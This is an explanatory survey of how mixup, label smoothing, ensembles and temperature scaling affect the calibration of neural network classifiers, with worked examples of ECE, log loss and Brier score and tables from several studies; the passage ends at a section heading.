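# Mixup, ensembles and data augmentation: their effects on neural network calibration

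## Confidence, calibration and the three techniques

A neural network classifier sorts an input, such as a photograph, into one of a fixed set of classes and gives each class a probability. The classifier is calibrated when those probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Systems that act on the probabilities depend on this match. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) gives the example of a diagnostic model that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 70 per cent. That figure is useful to a doctor only if about 70 in 100 such patients have the disease.

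Mixup, ensembles and data augmentation are common ways to make a classifier more accurate, and all three also affect calibration. Mixup trains a network on blended pairs of examples. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. Ordinary data augmentation trains on altered copies of each example, such as mirror images. Each can improve calibration when used alone, but combining them can make it worse. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that ensembles of mixup-trained networks were more accurate than ensembles without mixup but worse calibrated, because their predicted probabilities were well below their accuracy.

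### Confidence and the confidence gap

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and car become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat, and the confidence is that probability, 0.67.

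The confidence gap is a classifier's accuracy minus its mean confidence over a whole test set. A classifier with 80 per cent accuracy and 90 per cent mean confidence has a gap of −10 points and is overconfident. A positive gap means underconfidence. Wen and colleagues use this sign convention, but some papers subtract accuracy from mean confidence instead.

The overall gap is a crude figure, because a classifier can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. The stricter requirement, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it, is that accuracy equals confidence at every level of confidence $p$:

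$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Researchers cannot check for perfect calibration directly on a finite test set, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. They instead sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins lie below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large deviation may come from only a few images.

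### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within a bin. Take 1,000 predictions and bins a fifth wide, the lowest two of them empty:

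| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | −0.06 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.05, or 5 per cent. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses "estimated" rather than "expected" for the E, since the number comes from a sample.

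Nearly every study of mixup and ensembles reports ECE. Its worst fault for this subject is that it uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time has an ECE of 10 per cent whether its confidence is always 0.9 or always 0.7. A technique that lowered its confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 would therefore replace overconfidence with underconfidence without changing the ECE.

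Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists a signed version of ECE that omits the absolute value, so the sum reduces to the overall confidence gap. In the table that gap is only −0.01 because the errors in the top and bottom bins nearly cancel, so the signed figure should be reported alongside ECE. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, use overconfidence error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each excess by the bin's confidence. For the table, this gives 0.5 × 0.96 × 0.06 ≈ 0.029. Overconfidence error ignores underconfidence, so a model that is far too cautious can score zero.

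ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the same 1,000 predictions go into a single bin, the ECE drops from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) describe this effect in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. Narrower bins reduce it, but they hold fewer predictions, so each bin's accuracy becomes noisier. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) treats this trade-off between resolution and statistical confidence as intrinsic to binning. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes a warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or by accident. Some researchers give every bin the same number of predictions instead of the same width, which helps with sparse bins, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) still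 describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to implementation. Lane notes that the measured ECE of an equally well calibrated model shrinks as the test set grows.

Even without bins, ECE can change sharply when predictions barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example with two inputs, which can be read as equally common and of opposite classes. A predictor that outputs 1/2 for both has an ECE of zero. If each output shifts slightly toward the correct class, the predictor is always right but its confidence is barely above 1/2, so its ECE jumps to almost 1/2.

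Calibration results also depend on which probabilities are checked. ECE in its usual form looks only at the predicted class. Nixon and colleagues compared two versions of histogram binning, a method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed for similar confidences on held-out data. One version pools all classes and the other treats each class separately. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the pooled version had the lower ordinary ECE, at 1.5 per cent against 8.3 per cent. When ECE was computed class by class, the other version had the lower error, at 15.6 per cent against 18.1 per cent. The ranking of two methods can thus depend on the measure. A large difference in ECE between models tested under one protocol is still informative, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between two papers with different bins and test sets means very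 little.

### Log loss and the Brier score

A classifier can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. Lane points out that if 60 per cent of the examples belong to one class, a classifier that ignores the input and always gives that class a probability of 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, make the same point about any model that always outputs the base rates of the classes.

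Such a model can be detected by its low accuracy, but a similar model can have high accuracy. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took a vision transformer, a widely used type of image classifier, and kept its predicted classes on ImageNet but replaced every confidence with one constant, the model's accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. On the remaining 40,000 images, accuracy stayed at 85.14 per cent and ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18 per cent, even though the model's confidence no longer separated its safe predictions from its doubtful ones.

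Proper scores catch the trick. A proper score is a measure that is best, on average, when the classifier outputs the true probabilities. The two in common use are log loss and the Brier score:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i) \qquad\quad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

$p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class of example $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Some authors also divide the Brier score by the number of classes. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days of a certain kind. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.42, while forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 both have an expected score of 0.50, so overestimating the probability by 0.2 worsens the score as much as underestimating it by 0.2. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A probability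 of 0.9 for the true class gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of zero gives an infinite loss, so a few mislabelled test images can dominate the average.

For the transformer with constant confidence, log loss more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275. Log loss rose this much because Chidambaram and Ge spread the remaining 14.9 per cent of the probability evenly over the other 999 classes. Whenever the model was wrong, the true class had a probability of about 0.00015, which gives a log loss of 8.8.

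Proper scores mix accuracy with calibration, so a fall in log loss may only mean that the classifier gets more answers right. Telling what a technique did requires a proper score, ECE and the signed gap together, and early papers seldom report all three. Chidambaram and Ge note that Thulasidasan and colleagues, who studied mixup, and Wen and colleagues, who studied ensembles, reported only accuracy, ECE and close relatives of ECE. Chidambaram and Ge do not dispute the findings, and say that later work has repeatedly corroborated many results of this kind.

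### Mixup and other changes to the training data

Plain training shows the network each original example with a label that puts all the probability on one class. Papers call this empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced to improve accuracy and discourage memorization, instead draws two examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ at random and trains on their weighted average:

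$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$$

Suppose the first image is a cat, the second is a dog, and $\lambda$ = 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The mixed image looks like a cat with a faint dog showing through, and its label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. A label that puts probability on more than one class is called a soft label.

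The mixing strength $\alpha$ controls how evenly the images are blended. The Beta density of the weight $\lambda$ is proportional to $[\lambda(1-\lambda)]^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha = 1$ every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At 0.2 most weights fall close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero mixup turns into plain training. At 8 the weights cluster around one half. Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy on ImageNet and that large values made the network underfit. On the smaller CIFAR image sets they used $\alpha = 1$, and one network's error on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, fell from 25.6 to 21.1 per cent.

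Label smoothing softens the labels without changing the images. It moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the true class evenly to the others. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true class gets 0.9 and each of the others gets about 0.011.

Label-preserving augmentation changes the image but keeps its label. In vision, the usual operations are random crops and left-right flips, since a mirrored image of a cat still shows a cat. AugMix, a more elaborate method of this kind, applies several operations to one image, averages the results with random weights and blends that average with the original. An extra term in the training loss encourages the network to make similar predictions for the different versions. AugMix averages pixels much as mixup does, but it combines only versions of the same image, so the label doesn't need to be mixed.

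### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of $M$ networks, its members:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k \mid x)$$

The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture but start from different random weights, which is enough to make them err on different inputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the method for estimating uncertainty, whereas ensembles had previously been used mostly to raise accuracy. If four members choosing between cat and dog give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.40, the ensemble averages them and predicts cat with confidence 0.75. The members' average confidence is higher, at 0.80, because the fourth member predicts dog with confidence 0.60. Wu and Gales show that an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average.

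Training and running several networks takes a lot of computation, and substitutes such as MC-dropout need less. MC-dropout builds on dropout, a training method that switches off random units of a network at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpreted this as approximate Bayesian inference. MC-dropout leaves the random switching on at test time, runs the same input through the network several times (20 in the experiments of Wen and colleagues) and averages the outputs. Critics have questioned the Bayesian interpretation and raised concerns about the method's sensitivity to the dropout setting, as *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) recounts.

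In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix per layer. Each member multiplies that matrix, entry by entry, by the outer product of its own two vectors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the members share a million weights and each adds only 2,000.

### Temperature scaling

One can also adjust confidence after training. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

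$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The logits 2, 1 and 0 gave the cat a probability of 0.67. This falls to 0.51 at $T = 2$ and rises to 0.87 at $T = 0.5$. Temperature scaling uses the $T$ with the lowest log loss on held-out data. The ECE after scaling is called the recalibrated ECE, to distinguish it from the raw ECE before scaling.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that a higher temperature always makes a classifier's output for a given input more uncertain, by practically any reasonable measure. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a predicted class, so it leaves accuracy unchanged. A single temperature pushes every prediction in the same direction, as Wu and Gales point out, so it cannot correct the classifier in the table above, which needs more confidence in its least confident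 predictions and less in its most confident ones. The method also needs enough held-out data. If the classifier happens to make no mistakes on a small held-out set, the fit drives $T$ towards zero and confidence towards 100 per cent. With an ensemble, the result also depends on whether one scales before or after averaging.

### Overconfidence as the starting point

The modern study of calibration began in 2017, when Guo and colleagues showed that the deep networks of the day were overconfident. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, had a mean confidence close to its accuracy and an ECE of 4.9 per cent. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy and its ECE was 16.5 per cent. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.3 per cent.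 Before calibration, ECE was between 4 and 10 per cent on most of their image and text datasets.

They linked the problem to greater depth and width, to batch normalization (a method of stabilizing training) and to weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but did not claim to have established causes. Their proposed mechanism is still persuasive. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while test log loss got worse. Thulasidasan and colleagues suggested that one-class labels may also contribute, because they train the network to be completely certain about every training image.

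Against that background, almost anything that lowered confidence was bound to look like an improvement. Soft labels train a network to predict with less than full certainty, and averaging an ensemble's predictions dilutes its members' certainty. Whether these techniques also help newer models depends on whether those models still start out overconfident. Suppose a technique lowers mean confidence by 8 points and leaves accuracy unchanged. A network with a gap of −10 points would move to −2, and a paper would report a large gain in calibration. A network with a gap of −2 would move to +6, so its calibration would get worse. The evidence on mixup, ensembles and each combination of them therefore has to show whether the technique corrects an existing error or lowers confidence regardless of the starting point.

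## Experiments with mixup on single networks

Thulasidasan and colleagues ran the first experiments on mixup and calibration in 2019 and reported that mixup consistently made networks better calibrated than plain training. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes, 2020) found that mixup worsened calibration on four of five datasets. The two studies used different mixing strengths, and their plain networks were miscalibrated to different degrees. These differences explain much of the disagreement, and mixup results from 2026 mostly fit the same explanation.

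### Mixup compared with label smoothing

In their 2019 study, Thulasidasan and colleagues used four smaller image datasets and a very large one, ImageNet. The smaller ones were CIFAR-100, STL-10 and CIFAR-10, the last two of which hold photographs in ten classes, and Fashion-MNIST, which holds small grey pictures of clothing. On these, they trained networks of 16 to 34 layers (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, and kept the version from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. On ImageNet, they trained ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNeXt-101. For text, they trained a small convolutional network on two sets of film reviews (MR and IMDB) and one of questions (TREC). They blended the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, because averaging two sentences directly would produce nonsense.

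They compared mixup with two other ways to discourage certainty, label smoothing and an entropy penalty. The entropy penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class. They left out temperature scaling because it is applied after training, but Deng-Bao Wang and colleagues later made that comparison.

On the small image sets all three methods generally reduced overconfidence, and mixup usually had the lowest ECE. Mixup also lowered both ECE and overconfidence error on all three text sets. For ResNet-18 the paper gives exact figures, here in per cent:

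| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.1 | 2.3 | 78.3 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2 | 1.9 | 79.6 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 96.0 | 10.0 | 79.5 | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | 95.5 | 8.9 | 79.1 | 6.6 |

With moderate mixing, accuracy rose by about a point and calibration improved a little. The calibration improvement on CIFAR-100 may be smaller than it looks, because another table in the same paper lists a mixup ResNet-18 with the same accuracy, 79.57 per cent, and an ECE of 4.7 per cent, which is hardly better than plain training. Label smoothing did worse than plain training on both datasets, and so did the entropy penalty on CIFAR-10, at 4.6 per cent. These ResNet-18s were already fairly well calibrated, so no method had much to correct.

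On ImageNet, mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing with ResNeXt-101 but not with ResNet-50. Label smoothing clearly improved on plain training. Mixup was about 0.4 points more accurate than the other methods on both networks. With only two networks, one can't tell whether depth or something else caused the difference in calibration results between them.

Thulasidasan and colleagues also tracked calibration during training. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, confidence was below accuracy early in plain training and above it at the end, because accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising. With mixup, the two stayed much closer together. Even after 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ECE of the mixup networks showed no upward trend. Their training loss stayed well above zero, whereas the loss in plain training had long since reached zero.

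### Blended images with one-class labels

Mixup changes both the image and the label, and either change could explain the better calibration. Blended images give the network practically endless new examples, which makes memorization hard. Blended labels train the network to spread its probability over two classes.

To separate the effect of mixing images from that of mixing labels, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended images as usual but labelled each blend only with the class that made up more of it. A blend of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog, for example, got the label "cat". Across several datasets and networks, this version had no calibration benefit comparable to that of full mixup.

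Variety in the images is therefore not enough to improve calibration, at least in this form. The result is weaker evidence that soft labels are enough, because the altered version adds a new source of overconfidence. For example, it labels a nearly even blend of a cat and a dog "cat", which trains the network to be certain about an image that supports either answer. This could have cancelled a real benefit from the extra variety. Label smoothing tests the opposite combination, soft labels with ordinary images, and it made calibration worse in the ResNet-18 runs.

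The experiment also doesn't show whether the soft labels make a network less confident only on the images it is likely to get wrong or on all images. Either would reduce the ECE of an overconfident network.

Distillation provides further evidence on whether mixup reduces overconfidence only by softening labels. It trains a small network, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher, so the student learns from soft labels whether or not it sees blended images. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that students trained with mixup had lower ECE than students trained without it, at every temperature used to soften the teacher's probabilities. The paper concludes that mixup reduces overconfidence more than label softening alone does. That is plausible, but the teacher's probabilities are probably softer for blended images than for clean ones, so this comparison doesn't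 fully separate the effect of blending images from the effect of softer labels either.

### Mixing strength

A higher mixing strength $\alpha$ makes the labels softer. For two images of different classes, the larger label weight averages 0.90 at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.84 at 0.4 and 0.75 at 1. Some of the uncertainty a network learns from blended images carries over to ordinary test images, although the network could in principle learn to be unsure only about blends.

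When Thulasidasan and colleagues varied $\alpha$, ECE was lowest for $\alpha$ between about 0.2 and 0.4. Very small values gave results similar to training without mixup, and large values made the networks underconfident. Overconfidence error fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose, so choosing $\alpha$ by that measure alone would mean choosing the largest value available.

The effect was large for ResNet-18. At $\alpha$ = 1, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96 per cent and its ECE was 10 per cent. Confidence can't exceed 100 per cent, so overconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the error rate, here 4 points. Underconfidence must account for the remaining 6 points or more. Accuracy fell only from 96.2 per cent at $\alpha$ = 0.4 to 96.0 at $\alpha$ = 1, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the problem. The original mixup paper also used $\alpha$ = 1 on CIFAR.

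Thulasidasan and colleagues relate the underconfidence at high $\alpha$ to manifold intrusion, a term they take from earlier work on mixup. The manifold is the set of inputs that look like real data. Intrusion occurs when a blend matches a real example but has a different label. Suppose a classifier sorts shirts by a single number: 0 for small, 0.5 for medium and 1 for large. An even blend of a small and a large shirt is at 0.5 and has the label "half small, half large", although every real shirt at 0.5 is medium. The training data then contain contradictory labels for the same input, and the network gets its lowest loss by spreading probability over all three classes. At small $\alpha$ most blends stay close to one of the two originals, so these contradictions should be rarer.

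It is unclear how much collisions between blended and real images matter for photographs, since a blend of a cat and a dog looks like a double exposure and seldom resembles a real picture of a third animal. High $\alpha$ also softens the labels directly, which could produce underconfidence without any collisions. Varying $\alpha$ changes both the labels and the chance of collisions, so it does not separate their effects.

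### Datasets on which mixup made calibration worse

Maroñas and colleagues tested residual networks, wide residual networks and densely connected networks, including the 101-layer ResNet-101 and the 121-layer DenseNet-121, each with and without dropout. Besides CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used SVHN, which consists of photographed house-number digits, and two collections with about 200 classes each, one of bird species and one of car models. For Birds and Cars they started from networks already trained on ImageNet. Averaged over all their networks, the results in per cent were:

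| Dataset | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, mixup | ECE, plain | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.76 | 96.01 | 3.41 | 4.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.21 | 80.04 | 11.57 | 3.71 |
| SVHN | 96.32 | 96.41 | 1.90 | 5.00 |
| Birds | 78.51 | 79.63 | 2.39 | 14.22 |
| Cars | 86.74 | 86.67 | 2.06 | 18.13 |

Mixup improved calibration only on CIFAR-100. On Cars, ECE rose almost ninefold while accuracy stayed the same. Results were similar for the best network on each dataset, with mixup reducing ECE from 5.1 to 1.4 per cent on CIFAR-100 and raising it from 2.6 to 18.1 per cent on Cars.

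ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but overconfidence can't add more to it than the error rate. The mixup networks got 13.3 per cent of the Cars images wrong, so at least 4.8 of the 18.1 points of ECE must come from underconfidence. On SVHN, at least 1.4 of the 5.0 points must come from it. These minimums assume that every wrong answer came with full confidence, so the true shares are probably much larger.

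Log loss mostly moved in the same direction as ECE. With mixup, it rose from 0.52 to 0.71 on Cars and from 1.04 to 1.11 on Birds, and fell from 1.08 to 0.79 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, ECE rose by about a point, but the Brier score improved by about a quarter because the mixup networks also made fewer mistakes. Someone who cares about the overall quality of the probabilities would still choose mixup there.

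Maroñas and colleagues argue that there is no good reason to expect mixup to calibrate a network. Mixup makes confidence change linearly between training examples, but calibration depends on how often each class occurs among similar inputs, which the blending rule doesn't use. On this view, mixup calibrates a network only if the classes in the data happen to be linearly related. They suggest that CIFAR-100 is probably such a dataset, but their only evidence is that mixup worked well on it. The plain networks' ECE was 11.6 per cent on CIFAR-100 and at most 3.4 per cent on the other datasets, so a simpler explanation is that only CIFAR-100 had a large error to correct.

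They attribute the conflict with the 2019 study to the greater depth of their networks. But deeper networks tend to be worse calibrated because they are overconfident, and mixup ought to help an overconfident network more. This held on CIFAR-100, where mixup improved the calibration of every network except ResNet-18, which is shallow by comparison. Thulasidasan and colleagues had also found that mixup with $\alpha$ = 1 made ResNet-18 worse calibrated on CIFAR-100, raising its ECE from 4.9 to 9.1 per cent.

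Mixing strength explains more of the disagreement between the two studies. Maroñas and colleagues took $\alpha$ from the original mixup paper for the datasets it covered, so they used $\alpha = 1$ for CIFAR. At that value, mixup raised ECE on CIFAR-10 in both studies, so they agree on that dataset as well.

Maroñas and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ on validation data for SVHN, Birds and Cars. If they tuned it for accuracy, this would have done little to prevent underconfidence, because accuracy changed little between 0.4 and 1 in the 2019 paper. That paper used none of these three datasets, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Plain networks were about equally well calibrated on all three, but mixup added 3 points of ECE on SVHN, 12 on Birds and 16 on Cars. Nothing in the two studies explains why the increases differed so much. The loss function that Maroñas and colleagues propose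 as a remedy reduced most of these increases.

### Mixup as a baseline in 2026

Papers that propose new training methods now often compare them with mixup. These results are useful because they cover newer networks, but the researchers usually run mixup at a standard setting rather than tuning it for calibration.

The widest set comes from Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *OA-CutMix*, a paper on CutMix, which pastes a rectangle of one image into another and mixes the labels by area. They trained two ResNets and two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, from scratch on three datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at low resolution, and ImageNet-200 has the same classes at full resolution. Every network, including the ones without mixup, also saw label-preserving augmentation. Each cell gives ECE in per cent without and then with mixup:

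| Network | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.60 → 11.64 | 18.26 → 16.62 | 4.06 → 15.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.20 → 6.03 | 15.46 → 5.99 | 4.39 → 17.58 |
| DeiT-Ti | 7.56 → 6.49 | 17.01 → 4.02 | 3.47 → 7.88 |
| DeiT-S | 19.07 → 6.36 | 30.36 → 5.42 | 11.19 → 6.02 |

Mixup lowered ECE in all eight cases where ECE started at 7.56 per cent or more and raised it in all four where it started at 5.60 or less. Some of this would happen by chance, since extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones. But chance is a poor explanation for the rise from 4.4 to 17.6 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200. That network had an error rate of 12.3 per cent, so at least 5.3 points of its final ECE must be underconfidence.

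The ResNet-18 result on Tiny-ImageNet is harder to interpret. ECE fell slightly, from 18.3 to 16.6 per cent. Without the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, one can't tell whether mixup barely changed the network's overconfidence or replaced it with almost as much underconfidence.

In *TreemapMix*, Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026) trained four compact vision transformers on the full ImageNet, three times each. Without augmentation, ECE was between 3.6 and 4.5 per cent. Mixup raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, but it also raised ECE to between 7.5 and 8.7 per cent. These networks had little calibration error to correct, and mixup increased it, as it had on SVHN and ImageNet-200. Augmenting single images also raised ECE, to between 5.2 and 6.3 per cent, so augmentation can worsen the calibration of a fairly well calibrated network even without mixed labels.

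A result from Bassam and colleagues suggests that the effect of mixup on calibration depends heavily on the data. They trained a network they call ViT-Wee with a combination of mixup and CutMix. Its ECE was 9.1 per cent on ImageNet, but 0.6 per cent on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have over a thousand images and others as few as five. The three other image-mixing methods they tried gave 10.7 to 28.5 per cent on that version. Accuracy there was only about 42 per cent. A network that learns from so few examples of many classes would normally be badly overconfident, so a method that strongly lowers confidence may have brought it close to the right level. This is a guess, because they give no figure for plain training on that dataset.

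All of these results could suggest a simple rule, that mixup helps when plain ECE is high and harms when it is low. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, provide the exception. They used $\alpha$ = 0.2, and mixup reduced ECE in all six of these cases, averaged over three runs:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.36 → 1.74 | 9.19 → 5.40 | 5.54 → 3.30 |
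| ResNet-101 | 3.26 → 1.61 | 8.97 → 4.93 | 5.95 → 1.89 |

The CIFAR-10 column makes a good comparison with Maroñas and colleagues, whose plain networks started from almost the same ECE, 3.4 per cent. Mixup at $\alpha$ = 1 raised it to 4.4, and mixup at 0.2 roughly halved it. The networks and training schedules differed, but the results fit what the 2019 study found when it varied $\alpha$ directly. Light mixing can correct a small error that heavy mixing would overcorrect. Xie and colleagues also found lower ECE with mixup when they fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on three sets of science questions, although the reduction was less than a percentage point on two of them.

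Their work also helps to explain why the baseline ECE differs so much between papers. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain ResNet-50 had an ECE of 5.5 per cent after 100 epochs in their experiments and 15.5 per cent after 400 epochs in those of Nauen and colleagues. Xie and colleagues observed in several models that ECE reaches its minimum early in training and then rises while accuracy improves only slightly. Longer training is therefore probably part of the reason for the gap, though the two recipes also differed in augmentation. Because baselines vary this much, knowing the network and dataset is not enough to predict whether mixup will help.

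*ADC-RANet* (2026) takes a more direct approach and measures the signed gap before applying mixup. Its network has several exits and can stop computing as soon as an intermediate prediction is confident enough, so an overconfident exit stops too early and returns wrong answers. The paper reports mean confidence minus accuracy for each exit, the reverse of the sign convention used here. It adopts mixup because the original network was overconfident across its exits.

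## Experiments that combine ensembles with mixup and other augmentation

Because mixup and ensembles both tend to lower confidence, using them together may lower it too far. Wen and colleagues tested this with the Wide ResNet 28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of channels per layer. They built deep ensembles and BatchEnsembles with four members each, as well as MC-dropout ensembles. Every network also trained on random crops and flips, so the "plain" rows below still include ordinary augmentation. Figures are in per cent:

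| Ensemble | Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Plain | 96.66 | 0.78 | 82.7 | 2.1 |
| Deep ensemble | Mixup | 97.11 | 6.15 | 83.90 | 9.42 |
| BatchEnsemble | Plain | 96.22 | 1.8 | 81.85 | 2.8 |
| BatchEnsemble | Mixup | 96.98 | 6.4 | 83.12 | 9.7 |

Mixup raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points but increased ECE to between three and eight times its original value. MC-dropout showed the same pattern. The ECE increases were far larger than the variation between training runs, which was at most half a point for BatchEnsemble.

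All the CIFAR results use a mixing strength of $\alpha = 1$. Wen and colleagues chose this value because it gave the best result in their search. They probably mean the best accuracy, since they add that the value agrees with the original mixup paper. Thulasidasan and colleagues found in 2019 that single networks trained with this value were already badly underconfident on CIFAR-10. The table therefore shows that heavy mixing harms these ensembles, but not what light mixing would do.

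The effect almost disappears on ImageNet. Mixup raised the accuracy of a BatchEnsemble of ResNet-50s from 77.0 to 77.5 per cent and its ECE from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent. That increase in ECE is too small to support Wen and colleagues' view that this is another case of the problem. They don't report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for ImageNet, so it is also possible that mixup replaced overconfidence with about as much underconfidence.

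### Underconfidence in the reliability diagrams

The table alone shows that the mixup ensembles were underconfident on CIFAR-10. Overconfidence can contribute at most the deep ensemble's error rate, 2.89 per cent, so at least 3.3 points of the 6.15-point ECE must come from underconfidence. The same argument is inconclusive for CIFAR-100, where the error rate of 16 per cent is higher than the ECE.

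Wen and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100, plotting accuracy minus confidence for each of 15 bins, so points above zero mean underconfidence. They compared a single network and a BatchEnsemble, each with and without mixup. Only the two models with mixup were underconfident, and the BatchEnsemble was more underconfident than the single network.

The members of a BatchEnsemble share weights, so they are not copies of the single network in the diagram. Deep ensembles give a cleaner comparison because each member is an ordinary network that can also be tested alone. Wen and colleagues plotted deep ensembles and their members on CIFAR-10 and found the same underconfidence, even more clearly.

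In slides for a 2021 conference talk, Wen and colleagues describe the result as underconfidence from ensembles plus underconfidence from mixup. This is slightly imprecise, because the plain BatchEnsemble in their diagram was not underconfident. Averaging makes an ensemble less confident than its members, but whether it becomes underconfident depends on how confident the members were.

The finding doesn't depend on how ECE forms its bins. The harm also appeared in versions of ECE that use equally filled bins or check each class separately, and in two estimators designed to reduce ECE's bias. However, none of these measures is a proper scoring rule, so they can't determine whether the mixup ensembles' probabilities were worse overall or only underconfident.

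### Label smoothing

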